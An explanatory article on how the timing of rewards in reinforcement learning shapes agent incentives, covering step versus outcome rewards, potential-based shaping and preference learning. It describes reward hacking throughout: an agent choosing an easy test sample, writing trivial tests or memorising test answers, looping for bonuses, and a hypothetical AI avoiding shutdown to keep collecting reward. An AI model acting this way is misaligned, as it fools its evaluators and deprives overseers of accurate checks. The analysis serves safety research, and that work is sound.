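# Rewarding Steps or Whole Trajectories: How the Timing of Evaluation Shapes an AI System's Incentives

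## What can be rewarded, when, and how far back the reward reaches

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, an evaluator (a person, a program or another trained model) scores what it did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Engineers have long used it to train game-playing programs and robots. It is now also one of the main ways to turn large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into agents that search the web, write software or operate other tools over many turns.

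Anyone who sets up such training has to decide whether the evaluator scores the agent at points along the way, on what it has done so far, or once at the end, on the complete run. This decision affects how easily the algorithm can identify which actions mattered and which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent may score well by collecting intermediate scores without finishing the job, by producing work that impresses the evaluator without being good, or by using its early actions to change how someone will judge the later ones. People usually discuss this as "process versus outcome" supervision, a phrase that covers at least three decisions a designer can make separately.

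### The basic terms

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a web page or a chess position, and takes an action. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in any situation, and training changes the policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, places the calculation of reward in the environment because an agent must not be able to set its own reward at will. The agent may still affect its reward through ordinary actions.

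*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) represents a run as a string of alternating actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, with a fixed length of n pairs. The full string is a complete history, which most of the literature calls a trajectory or an episode. The string up to any earlier point is a partial history, or prefix. A language-model agent chooses each action based on the prefix, and *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) defines the agent's state at each turn as the history of observations and actions so far.

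A reward is a number. A step reward scores a single action or step, based on the history up to that point. A robot learning to walk might get one at every moment, in proportion to how far it has just moved forward. An outcome reward comes once, at the end, for the result or the whole trajectory. In chess, the textbook example, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the game ends.

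The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Often the sum is discounted, meaning that later rewards count for less. From step t onward, the return is

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of scale: with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The difference is small, but enough to make the shorter route preferable.

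Training relies heavily on two more quantities, value and advantage. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy. The advantage of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it, minus that value, so a positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average. In chess, a good sacrifice in the middle of the game gets an immediate reward of zero, like every other move before the end, but its advantage may be large because it raises the chance of winning. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a trajectory deserve credit for its reward. Many methods for training language-model agents reward only the trajectory as a whole, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), and credit assignment gets harder for them as runs grow longer.

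### What the evaluator scores

The thing scored can be a step, a prefix or the whole trajectory, and a "step" can be defined in different ways. A language-model agent takes turns, and within each turn it produces a long series of tokens (word fragments), each of which is also an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about training agents one step at a time, ends a step wherever a reward arrives or the environment responds with something the agent could act on. An evaluator scoring a prefix looks at the whole current draft, not only the latest edit. Sometimes a single moment doesn't contain enough information to judge. Murphy describes a scoring model for the video game Minecraft that scores the last several frames of play together, because one frame may not show whether the agent has sheared a sheep to get its wool.

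In theory, the choice between rewarding steps and rewarding whole trajectories matters less than it seems to, because any set of step rewards adds up to some score for the trajectory. Armstrong and colleagues define reward only on complete histories, and remark that their results also hold for reward functions that take values on partial ones. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements for an agent that searches for information and then answers a question. The agent can receive a reward for the final answer only, a single reward at the end that combines the scores for its individual turns with the score for the answer, or each turn's score at that turn. The second and third arrangements are "return-equivalent", meaning a given trajectory earns the same total under both, so the same policy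 is optimal. They differ in how much information the learning algorithm gets about which turn earned what. That can make a large difference to learning, but it gives the agent no new incentive to behave well.

### What the evaluator has seen

An evaluator can score a step before its consequences are known, judging only whether it looks like a good idea, or score it afterwards (hindsight feedback). The term "process supervision" means feedback on individual steps and doesn't specify when they are scored. It is usually done with a process reward model, which is trained to score each intermediate step. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2025) notes that these models sometimes score steps on their own merits and sometimes in relation to where the trajectory ends up.

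Developers often score steps by the outcomes that follow them, because this costs less than paying people to read each step. They start from a given step, let a model finish the task many times, and record how often it succeeds. As *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) points out, a label produced this way represents the probability of future success, which makes the process reward model essentially a value model. Someone who hears that a system was trained with "process rewards" therefore knows that the evaluator scored individual steps, but knows very little about what information those scores were based on.

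### How far back a reward reaches

The optimisation horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning it extends to the end of the episode. Training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest

r(now) + expected discounted sum of all later rewards,

whereas myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, r(now). Myopic training amounts to setting γ to 0. Horizons in between are possible too, either through a moderate γ, which makes later rewards fade gradually, or through a hard cut-off after some number of steps.

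A short horizon works only if the step rewards are informative. Murphy shows this with a few squares in a line, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal square at one end. With γ at 0, the move into the goal has a value of 1 and every other move has a value of 0, so the agent learns only the last step. With γ at 0.9, the value spreads back along the line, and the agent learns to take the shortest path.

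The horizon is a property of training, and knowing it tells us little about whether the agent can plan. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which produce coherent paragraphs even when trained only to predict the next token. A myopically trained agent may well carry out long projects, but its training never reinforces an early action based on a later action's reward.

The terms "process" and "outcome" are also most misleading here, because scoring every step does not shorten the horizon. If training adds up the step rewards over an episode, as it usually does, then an action at step one earns its own score plus credit for its effect on all later scores. If that action makes the second evaluation easier to pass, the total rises just as it would if the action had made the later work better, and the learning algorithm cannot tell the two apart.

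### An agent that picks its own test data

An example with made-up numbers combines the three decisions. An agent has to build a program that sorts customer complaints by department. At step one, it picks the sample of complaints that an evaluator will use to test the program. At step two, it delivers the program, and the evaluator scores it on that sample. The agent can pick a representative sample that includes difficult cases, or an easy one in which nearly every complaint names the right department in its first line.

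At step one, the evaluator sees only the sample, and gives the representative one 0.6 and the easy one 0.5. At step two, the program scores 0.7 on the representative sample and 1.0 on the easy one.

| How training uses the scores | Representative sample | Easy sample | Better-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score alone | 0.7 | 1.0 | Easy |
| Step scores, summed | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | Easy |
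| Step scores, one step at a time | 0.6 at step one | 0.5 at step one | Representative |

With a final score alone, nobody ever marks the choice of sample, so the result is no surprise. The middle row is more instructive. Here the step-one evaluator did the job properly and marked the easy sample down. But the markdown is only 0.1, and the easy sample earns it back three times over at step two. Under summed scores the evaluator's disapproval works as a price, and the agent does best by paying it. To change the agent's choice, the evaluator would have to mark the easy sample down by more than 0.3. Discounting could also do it, since the easy sample leads only while 0.5 + 1.0γ exceeds 0.6 + 0.7γ. That holds for any γ above one third, so discount factors of 0.9 or 0.99 leave the easy sample ahead. (Designers can construct step rewards that never alter which behaviour wins, a technique called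 potential-based shaping, but that would not help here, where the behaviour that wins on the final score is the wrong one.)

An agent optimised one step at a time chooses differently, even though the scores are the same. At step one it compares only 0.6 and 0.5, so it picks the representative sample, which scores 0.6. At step two the best it can do with that sample is 0.7. Its measured total is lower than that of the agent trained on summed scores, but its check is meaningful because the sample is representative.

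Improving the final review is another way to discourage the easy sample. Suppose a reviewer spots the easy sample with probability p and deducts 1 from the final score. The expected final score for the easy sample falls to 1.0 − p, so with a final score alone, honesty's 0.7 is higher only when p exceeds 0.3. A larger deduction reduces the detection rate needed, because the expected penalty is p times the deduction. A deduction of 3 would need a detection rate of only a little over one in ten. Summed step scores also reduce the threshold, to p above 0.2, because the step-one evaluator already removes 0.1 of the easy sample's advantage. Full-horizon training can therefore avoid producing the easy sample if reviewers catch the trick often enough, but a reviewer who catches a crude trick three times in ten may never catch a subtle one.

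One-step optimisation also depends on the step-one evaluator's judgement, because shortening the horizon stops later penalties from correcting an early choice as well as stopping later rewards from corrupting it. Suppose the step-one evaluator misjudges the easy sample and gives it 0.65, perhaps because it looks tidy. Since 0.65 beats 0.6, the agent picks the easy sample. The final reviewer cannot repair this mistake, even by catching the easy sample every time, because the point is deducted at step two and one-step training never carries that deduction back to the step-one choice. With a full horizon, the same deduction would have steered the agent away from the easy sample.

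What the evaluator has seen matters as much here as the horizon. Suppose the step-one evaluator waits for the final result and scores the sample by it, as the success-counting labels described above would. The easy sample then gets 1.0 at step one and the representative sample 0.7, so an agent trained one step at a time picks the easy sample after all. The agent is still trained only on the reward for each step, but the reward for step one now depends on the later score. Farquhar and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, computing step scores from the real final reward turns one-step training back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

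### Reward hacking, in one step or several

Picking the easy sample is reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. It happens because the reward measures something different from what the designer wants, and the agent learns to do what is rewarded.

Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for that action itself. For example, a sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, and they rate its answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent achieves a high return through an undesired strategy spread over several steps. At least two of these steps are needed together to achieve that return, and none of them is sufficient alone.

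Picking the easy sample, scored at 0.5, is a multi-step hack. It lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.1, and delivering the same program on the representative sample would bring only 0.7, so the agent needs both steps to get the 1.5. If the step-one evaluator misjudges the easy sample at 0.65, picking it also becomes a single-step hack, because the bad action is now rewarded immediately. Both kinds of hack are possible in a programming task from the same paper, where an agent writes test cases and then code that has to pass them. Writing correct but trivially easy tests and then sloppy code that passes them is a multi-step hack, whereas writing code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns memorised answers takes only one step.

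Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step reward hacking can be much harder to detect than the single-step kind, because there are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions and because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), describes strategies whose steps are each harmless but together produce something unintended, so an evaluator who inspects each step honestly may find nothing to object to. Longer runs give such strategies more room, and *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that hacking will become more pronounced in them, with the model exploiting its reward through a sequence of actions rather than a single shortcut. The paper leaves the question to future work.

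Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on where the designer draws the steps. Suppose the complaint-sorting agent hands in its sample and its program as one submission with one score. The easy sample is then a single-step hack, and one-step optimisation favours it by 1.0 to 0.7, just as a final score does. Splitting a task into steps protects against this trick only if the split falls between the set-up and the payoff and someone can judge the set-up on its own. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink steps only until they can evaluate each one accurately.

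## When step rewards and a final score favour the same behaviour

Designers add step rewards because a single score at the end gives the learning algorithm little information to learn from. But the agent may then earn more by collecting step rewards than by doing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a lecture on the problem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that pointed towards the goal.

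### A loop that pays

A few squares in a line are enough to reproduce the problem. The goal is at one end, and reaching it earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away.

Suppose the agent is one square from the goal. If it finishes, it gets 10 + 1 = 11. If it steps back and then forward again, it gets 0 + 1 and is where it started, so it can repeat the trick. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth

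0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7.

The reward for reaching the goal would have to be nearly 49 before finishing became the better choice. A time limit doesn't fix this either. With 101 steps and no discounting, the agent's best plan is to make 50 round trips and then finish, for a total of 61. That agent reaches the goal in every episode, so a designer who checked only the success rate would see nothing wrong.

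The natural fix is to deduct as much for moving away from the goal as the agent gets for moving toward it. In an example from Klassen's lecture, the agent loses 1 point for every step, and the designer adds 3 for a step in the right direction. A step forward then scores +2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 point from each round trip. If the designer also deducts 3 for a step in the wrong direction, the step back scores −4 and the round trip totals −2, the same as without any bonus.

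### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. (A state contains everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next.) When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

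the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Φ can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

Writing out the added rewards for a run of three steps, each discounted back to the start, shows why:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
+ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
+ γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the added rewards are summed, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). For a run of N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes between the two ends. If the potential is zero wherever the run stops, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every possible run. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet, so the added rewards do not change which run is best.

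In the line of squares, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a step forward adds 1 and a step back subtracts 1, so the loop earns nothing. With γ at 0.99, stepping back from distance 1 to distance 2 adds 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98, and returning adds 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01. Repeating this loop forever earns a discounted total of 1, the same as the bonus for stepping into the goal from distance 1.

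| Rewards in use (γ = 0.99, agent one square from the goal) | Finish at once | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 10 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step forward | 11 | 49.7 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 11 | 1 |

Shaping can make an agent prefer a worse outcome if the potential is not zero where the run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first for any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whichever state ends the run, even if only a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.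 As a result, shaping cannot give partial credit. A run that times out beside the goal collects the same total shaping reward as one that times out far away, because the last step cancels what the agent had gained from shaping.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem is about which policies are optimal. It assumes that training discounts rewards with the same γ that appears in F. Without discounting, Klassen's version also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state where rewards stop.

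Potential-based shaping gives no guarantee about learning speed. It lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions' advantages don't change. According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potential built into its initial estimates of each action's value. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and the learner needs experience to correct it if it is bad.

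The best potential to use for shaping is the true value of each state under optimal play. The expected shaped reward for an action then equals its advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one, so an agent that considered only its next reward would act optimally. But anyone who knows those values has already solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. On a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

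Most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses, which come with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of teaching a humanoid robot to run, notes that reports of faster learning with potential-based rewards come mostly from grid worlds and other simple systems.

Shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward. Suppose the designer of the complaint-sorting agent had used the step-one evaluator's scores as potentials. With no discounting, the agent would have gained them at step one and lost the same amount at step two, so the easy test sample would still have scored the full 0.3 higher overall. A designer who distrusts the final score wants step rewards that can change which behaviour is best, and potential-based shaping cannot provide them.

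Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive factor or adding a constant, any other change to the reward can make the agent's best policy a bad one in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Designers often do know more. For example, if they knew that the agent on the line of squares could never step back, the simple +1 bonus would be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

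### The ordering condition of October 2026

For a particular task, then, a designer needs a test that applies to any step rewards, whatever their form. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state one for agents that choose each action based on the history so far. Take some history h and consider each available action in turn. Assume the agent continues afterwards in whatever way earns the most step reward, with later rewards discounted as in training. The actions with the highest expected total are the process-optimal actions at h. The outcome-optimal actions are the ones that come out best when the final score replaces the step rewards in the same calculation. Every process-optimal policy is also outcome-optimal if and only if

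process-optimal actions at h ⊆ outcome-optimal actions at h, for every history h.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The step rewards can therefore favour only one of several equally good actions, but they must not let a bad action tie with a good one, because an agent could then choose the bad one without losing any reward.

This nearly restates the definition of "optimal", and the proof takes only a few lines. It is still useful because it shifts attention from the score for a single step to the cumulative value of an action. The same test applies to schemes that spread a final score over earlier steps, such as TRACE, a method for long agent runs. But running the test requires knowing the outcome-optimal actions, which nobody knows for a realistic task.

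Wu and colleagues also give a version that tolerates errors. Suppose that, judged by the final score, every wrong action is worth at least m less than the best one. If the cumulative step rewards misstate each action's value by less than m/2, the best action still ranks first. With true values of 0.8 and 0.6, errors below 0.1 can't change the ranking. When two actions are nearly equal in value, even a tiny error can reverse their order, but choosing the wrong one then lowers the final score only slightly.

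Potential-based shaping meets the condition. At any history, it multiplies the outcome value of every action by the same discount and subtracts the same potential, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

A reward for immediate progress can favour different behaviour from the final score. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the answer to a question is yes. It can run a test that gives the right answer 75% of the time, with a penalty of 0.01 per run. If the first test comes back "no", the agent still thinks yes is more likely, by 57% to 43%, so one test can't change its answer and its expected accuracy stays at 80%. If the step reward is the immediate gain in expected accuracy minus the penalty, the first test earns −0.01, and an agent trained on that reward alone answers straight away. But two results of "no" in a row would make "no" the better answer. An agent that tests once, and tests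 again only after a "no", is right 86.25% of the time and incurs an average penalty of 0.0135, so the final score favours running the first test.

Wu and colleagues experimented with a task of this kind, in which an agent had to identify a hidden target and could first pay for clues from several tools. The task was small enough that they could compute the best policy exactly. Agents trained on the final score behaved most like that policy, while those trained on one-step progress came closest to choosing each step by considering only the next clue. Potential-shaped rewards again produced behaviour close to the best policy. These differences also appeared when they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on plain-English descriptions of the tools.

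They then varied the discount factor, which sets how much credit an action receives for later progress. On test histories chosen to separate the two policies, the trained agents switched from one-step behaviour to full planning at a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.7. Violations of the ordering condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. With no discounting, these particular progress scores add up to the expected final score minus a constant, because the sum again telescopes.

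A longer horizon therefore fixed the progress reward here, whereas on the line of squares a long horizon makes the agent loop. With γ at 0, an agent that gets +1 for each step forward walks to the goal. The effects differ because gains and losses in expected accuracy cancel over a run, while bonuses without matching penalties accumulate. These experiments used small tasks and a handwritten scorer, so they didn't test what happens when an agent exploits the errors of a learned step scorer, a problem that arises with mathematical reasoning.

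### Can step rewards express every preference?

The reverse question is whether any set of step rewards adds up to a given preference over whole trajectories. The answer depends on what the evaluator of each step can see. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on how the agent got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. This holds whether the designer specifies a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

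The reason is easiest to see with two steps. An agent writes a report in two parts. The client accepts British or American spelling, provided both parts match. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the spelling of each part, judged separately. For British–British to beat British–American,

r₁(British) + r₂(British) > r₁(British) + r₂(American),

so r₂(British) must be greater than r₂(American). For American–American to beat American–British, r₂(American) must be greater than r₂(British). Both cannot be true. Discounting the second reward doesn't help, because it shrinks both sides of each comparison equally.

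*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make exactly the policies in a set optimal when, and only when, the set consists of every policy that keeps to a list of approved actions for each state. Both spellings would have to be on the list for both parts of the report, so the mixed reports would be optimal too. Similarly, no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

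Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, and most settings had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done, but people often require consistency, and that requirement has this structure.

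Letting the reward depend on the history removes the difficulty. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a preference that satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, which ensure that a single number u(h) can represent how good each history is. They then define the reward for a step as the change in that number:

r = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step).

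The sum telescopes to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising the utility of the complete history. In the spelling example, the evaluator gives 0 for the first part, whichever spelling it uses, and 1 for the second part if its spelling matches the first.

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward is enough only if the preference satisfies one more axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two possible futures can make the difference between them matter less, but it cannot reverse which one is better. The spelling task violates the axiom because the better spelling for the second part, British or American, is whichever one the first part used.

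History-based rewards cost more to compute. In general the evaluator needs a complete memory of the run, and Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. Often a designer can add just the relevant fact to the state, such as the spelling used so far, and a Markov reward on the enlarged state is then sufficient. A language-model agent already acts on its whole history, so most of the extra burden falls on the evaluator. One who sees only the latest step cannot reward consistency, while one who reads the whole prefix can. (History-based rewards also appear in proposals to stop agents tampering with their evaluation.)

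Even a score for the whole trajectory cannot express some goals. If an agent may spend at most £1 per run on average, whether a £2 run is acceptable depends on how much the other runs cost, so no score for an individual trajectory can capture the rule. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on an expected total can violate the standard axioms.

When only the complete trajectory matters, the designer can also give unfinished work any utility, because the intermediate utilities cancel in the telescoping sum. Suppose the evaluator values a first part in British spelling at 0.3 and one in American spelling at 0. A second part in the same spelling then adds 0.7 to the British report and 1 to the American one, so both total 1. An agent trained on the undiscounted sum has no reason to prefer either spelling. An agent trained on each step's reward alone gets 0.3 for a British first part and 0 for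 an American one, so it always chooses British.

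## When feedback on unfinished behaviour mistakes means for ends

In the spelling example, a designer could write down what each unfinished report was worth. For many tasks nobody can do that, so developers train a reward function on people's judgements, and those people usually judge unfinished behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established this approach. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted their choices, and the agent trained on the sum of the rewards the network predicted.

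Someone may prefer one clip to another because more has gone right in it so far, or because it ends in a more promising position. If the learning algorithm cannot distinguish between these reasons, the agent may get a reward for being about to succeed, and it can then keep collecting that reward by staying in that position and never succeeding.

### What a choice between two segments means

To learn from such choices, an algorithm needs a model of how people make them. The usual models give each segment of behaviour a score and turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

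P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. The models differ in how they calculate the score. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards in the segment, or partial return:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T).

Here s₀ is the first state in the segment and s_T the last. Nothing that might happen after the clip ends affects the score. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add what the person expects to happen next, which gives the bootstrapped return:

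score = r(s₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T).

V(s_T) is the return the person expects from the final state onwards, including that state's own reward. It depends on the person's beliefs, which may be wrong.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare segments by regret, meaning how far each one falls short of the best possible play from its starting point:

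regret = V\*(s₀) − [r(s₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V\*(s_T)].

V\* is the value of a state under optimal play, and people tend to prefer the segment with less regret. This formula assumes that outcomes don't depend on chance. When they do, Knox and colleagues instead add up how far each decision falls short of the best one, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

In their example, two cars are near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. The other was in danger of crashing but escaped with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 100 for a crash, the first car can no longer stop, and a scrape was the best possible outcome for the second car.

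| Score | Car about to crash | Car that got away with a scrape | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −5 | About to crash |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 − 100 = −100 | −5 + 0 = −5 | Scrape |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 | Scrape |

Most people would presumably choose the scrape. Knox and colleagues also tested the models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned the rewards in a game about a delivery van. They scored each model's prediction error, where lower is better and random guessing gets 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment whose position had improved more. So people do look ahead, although the regret model still leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

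Regret and bootstrapped return lead to different conclusions when people are mistaken about the environment. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge will prefer to see it go left. An algorithm that uses the regret model, and assumes the person knows the layout, will infer that something at the left edge is rewarding. An algorithm that uses bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to V, the person's expectations, and still learn that only the treasure is rewarding.

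### A small error that makes the worst policy look best

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what happens when a learned reward function contains some value as well as reward. They say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from multiplying by a positive factor or adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*, with β above 0 and at most 1.

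The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy consists entirely of value.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it chooses "move" there, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, and otherwise remains where it is. The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From there, "move" takes the agent to the goal, which has a reward of M, and "stay" keeps it in the intermediate state. The goal always leads back to the common state. The task never ends, and the person wants the highest average reward per step.

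Let M be 20 and ε be 1/50. The intended policy is to always move. An agent that follows it spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It collects −1 + 20 = 19 over 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step. The worst policy is to move to the intermediate state and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 in the intermediate state. The full round yields 1 + 20 = 21 over 52 steps, or 0.40 per step, whereas staying in the intermediate state yields 1 per step. Training on the proxy therefore favours the worst policy. The reward at the goal is still 20 times as large as in the intermediate state, but the agent can reach the goal only about once every 52 steps.

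Conflation produces this kind of proxy because the intermediate state is valuable. Since the task never ends, Marklund and colleagues measure a state's value by how much reward the agent can expect from it beyond the long-run average. An agent in the intermediate state has skipped an average wait of 50 steps, each worth 0.37, so that state is worth about 18.3 more than the common state, while the goal is worth 19.6 more than the common state.

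| Reward used in training | Common | Intermediate | Goal | Average for the full round | Average for staying at the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.37 | −1 |
| 90% reward, 10% value | 0 | 0.93 | 19.96 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Value alone | 0 | 18.27 | 19.63 | 0.73 | 18.27 |

With these numbers, staying earns the higher proxy reward once β exceeds about 0.07. For small ε and large M, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it takes less conflation to favour staying when the goal is rarer and more rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, some values of M and ε make every policy that maximises the proxy earn the lowest possible true average, −1.

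### How sensible choices produce a bad reward function

The person giving the feedback need not make any mistake. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, with correct expectations, and the algorithm assumes that they choose by partial return. The person compares two segments of one step each, both starting in state s. One ends in state x and the other in state y. The person's scores are r(s) + V\*(x) and r(s) + V\*(y), and since r(s) is the same in both, the choice depends only on

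V\*(x) − V\*(y).

The algorithm gives the segments scores of r̂(s) + r̂(x) and r̂(s) + r̂(y), which differ by r̂(x) − r̂(y). To predict the person's choices, it has to make this difference equal V\*(x) − V\*(y). Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant. This is the most extreme form of conflation, because the algorithm has learned only value.

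In the three-state example, a person who sees one agent still waiting in the common state and another reaching the intermediate state will almost always prefer the second, because its position is better by 18.3. Moving on to the goal is better than staying in the intermediate state by about 1.4, so the person picks the goal about 80% of the time. Both preferences are sensible, but together they give the intermediate state a reward of 18.27 (last row of the table), and an agent that maximises the average of this reward will never leave that state.

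### Tasks where the error does serious damage

A mild preference for promising positions does little harm in many tasks. Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make it severe:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Many tasks that end on success have the first property, since the agent can collect the final reward only once. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion, such as handwashing, for about a minute, then for longer intervals. If the learned reward counts each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist collects the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.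 They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that someone wants to shut down. If the system earns reward for steps towards shutdown, it can gain by repeating those steps and staying on.

They also point to an experiment in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on rewards learned from clips of about 1.7 seconds. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, and the learned reward was high as it moved up. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about people. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips by the game's actual score, so the reward for climbing may not have come from human foresight. Such exploits persisted only when the researchers stopped collecting new preferences during training. New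 comparisons would include clips of the agent idling on the ladder, and annotators could mark those down.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact blends of reward and value.

### Possible cures and their costs

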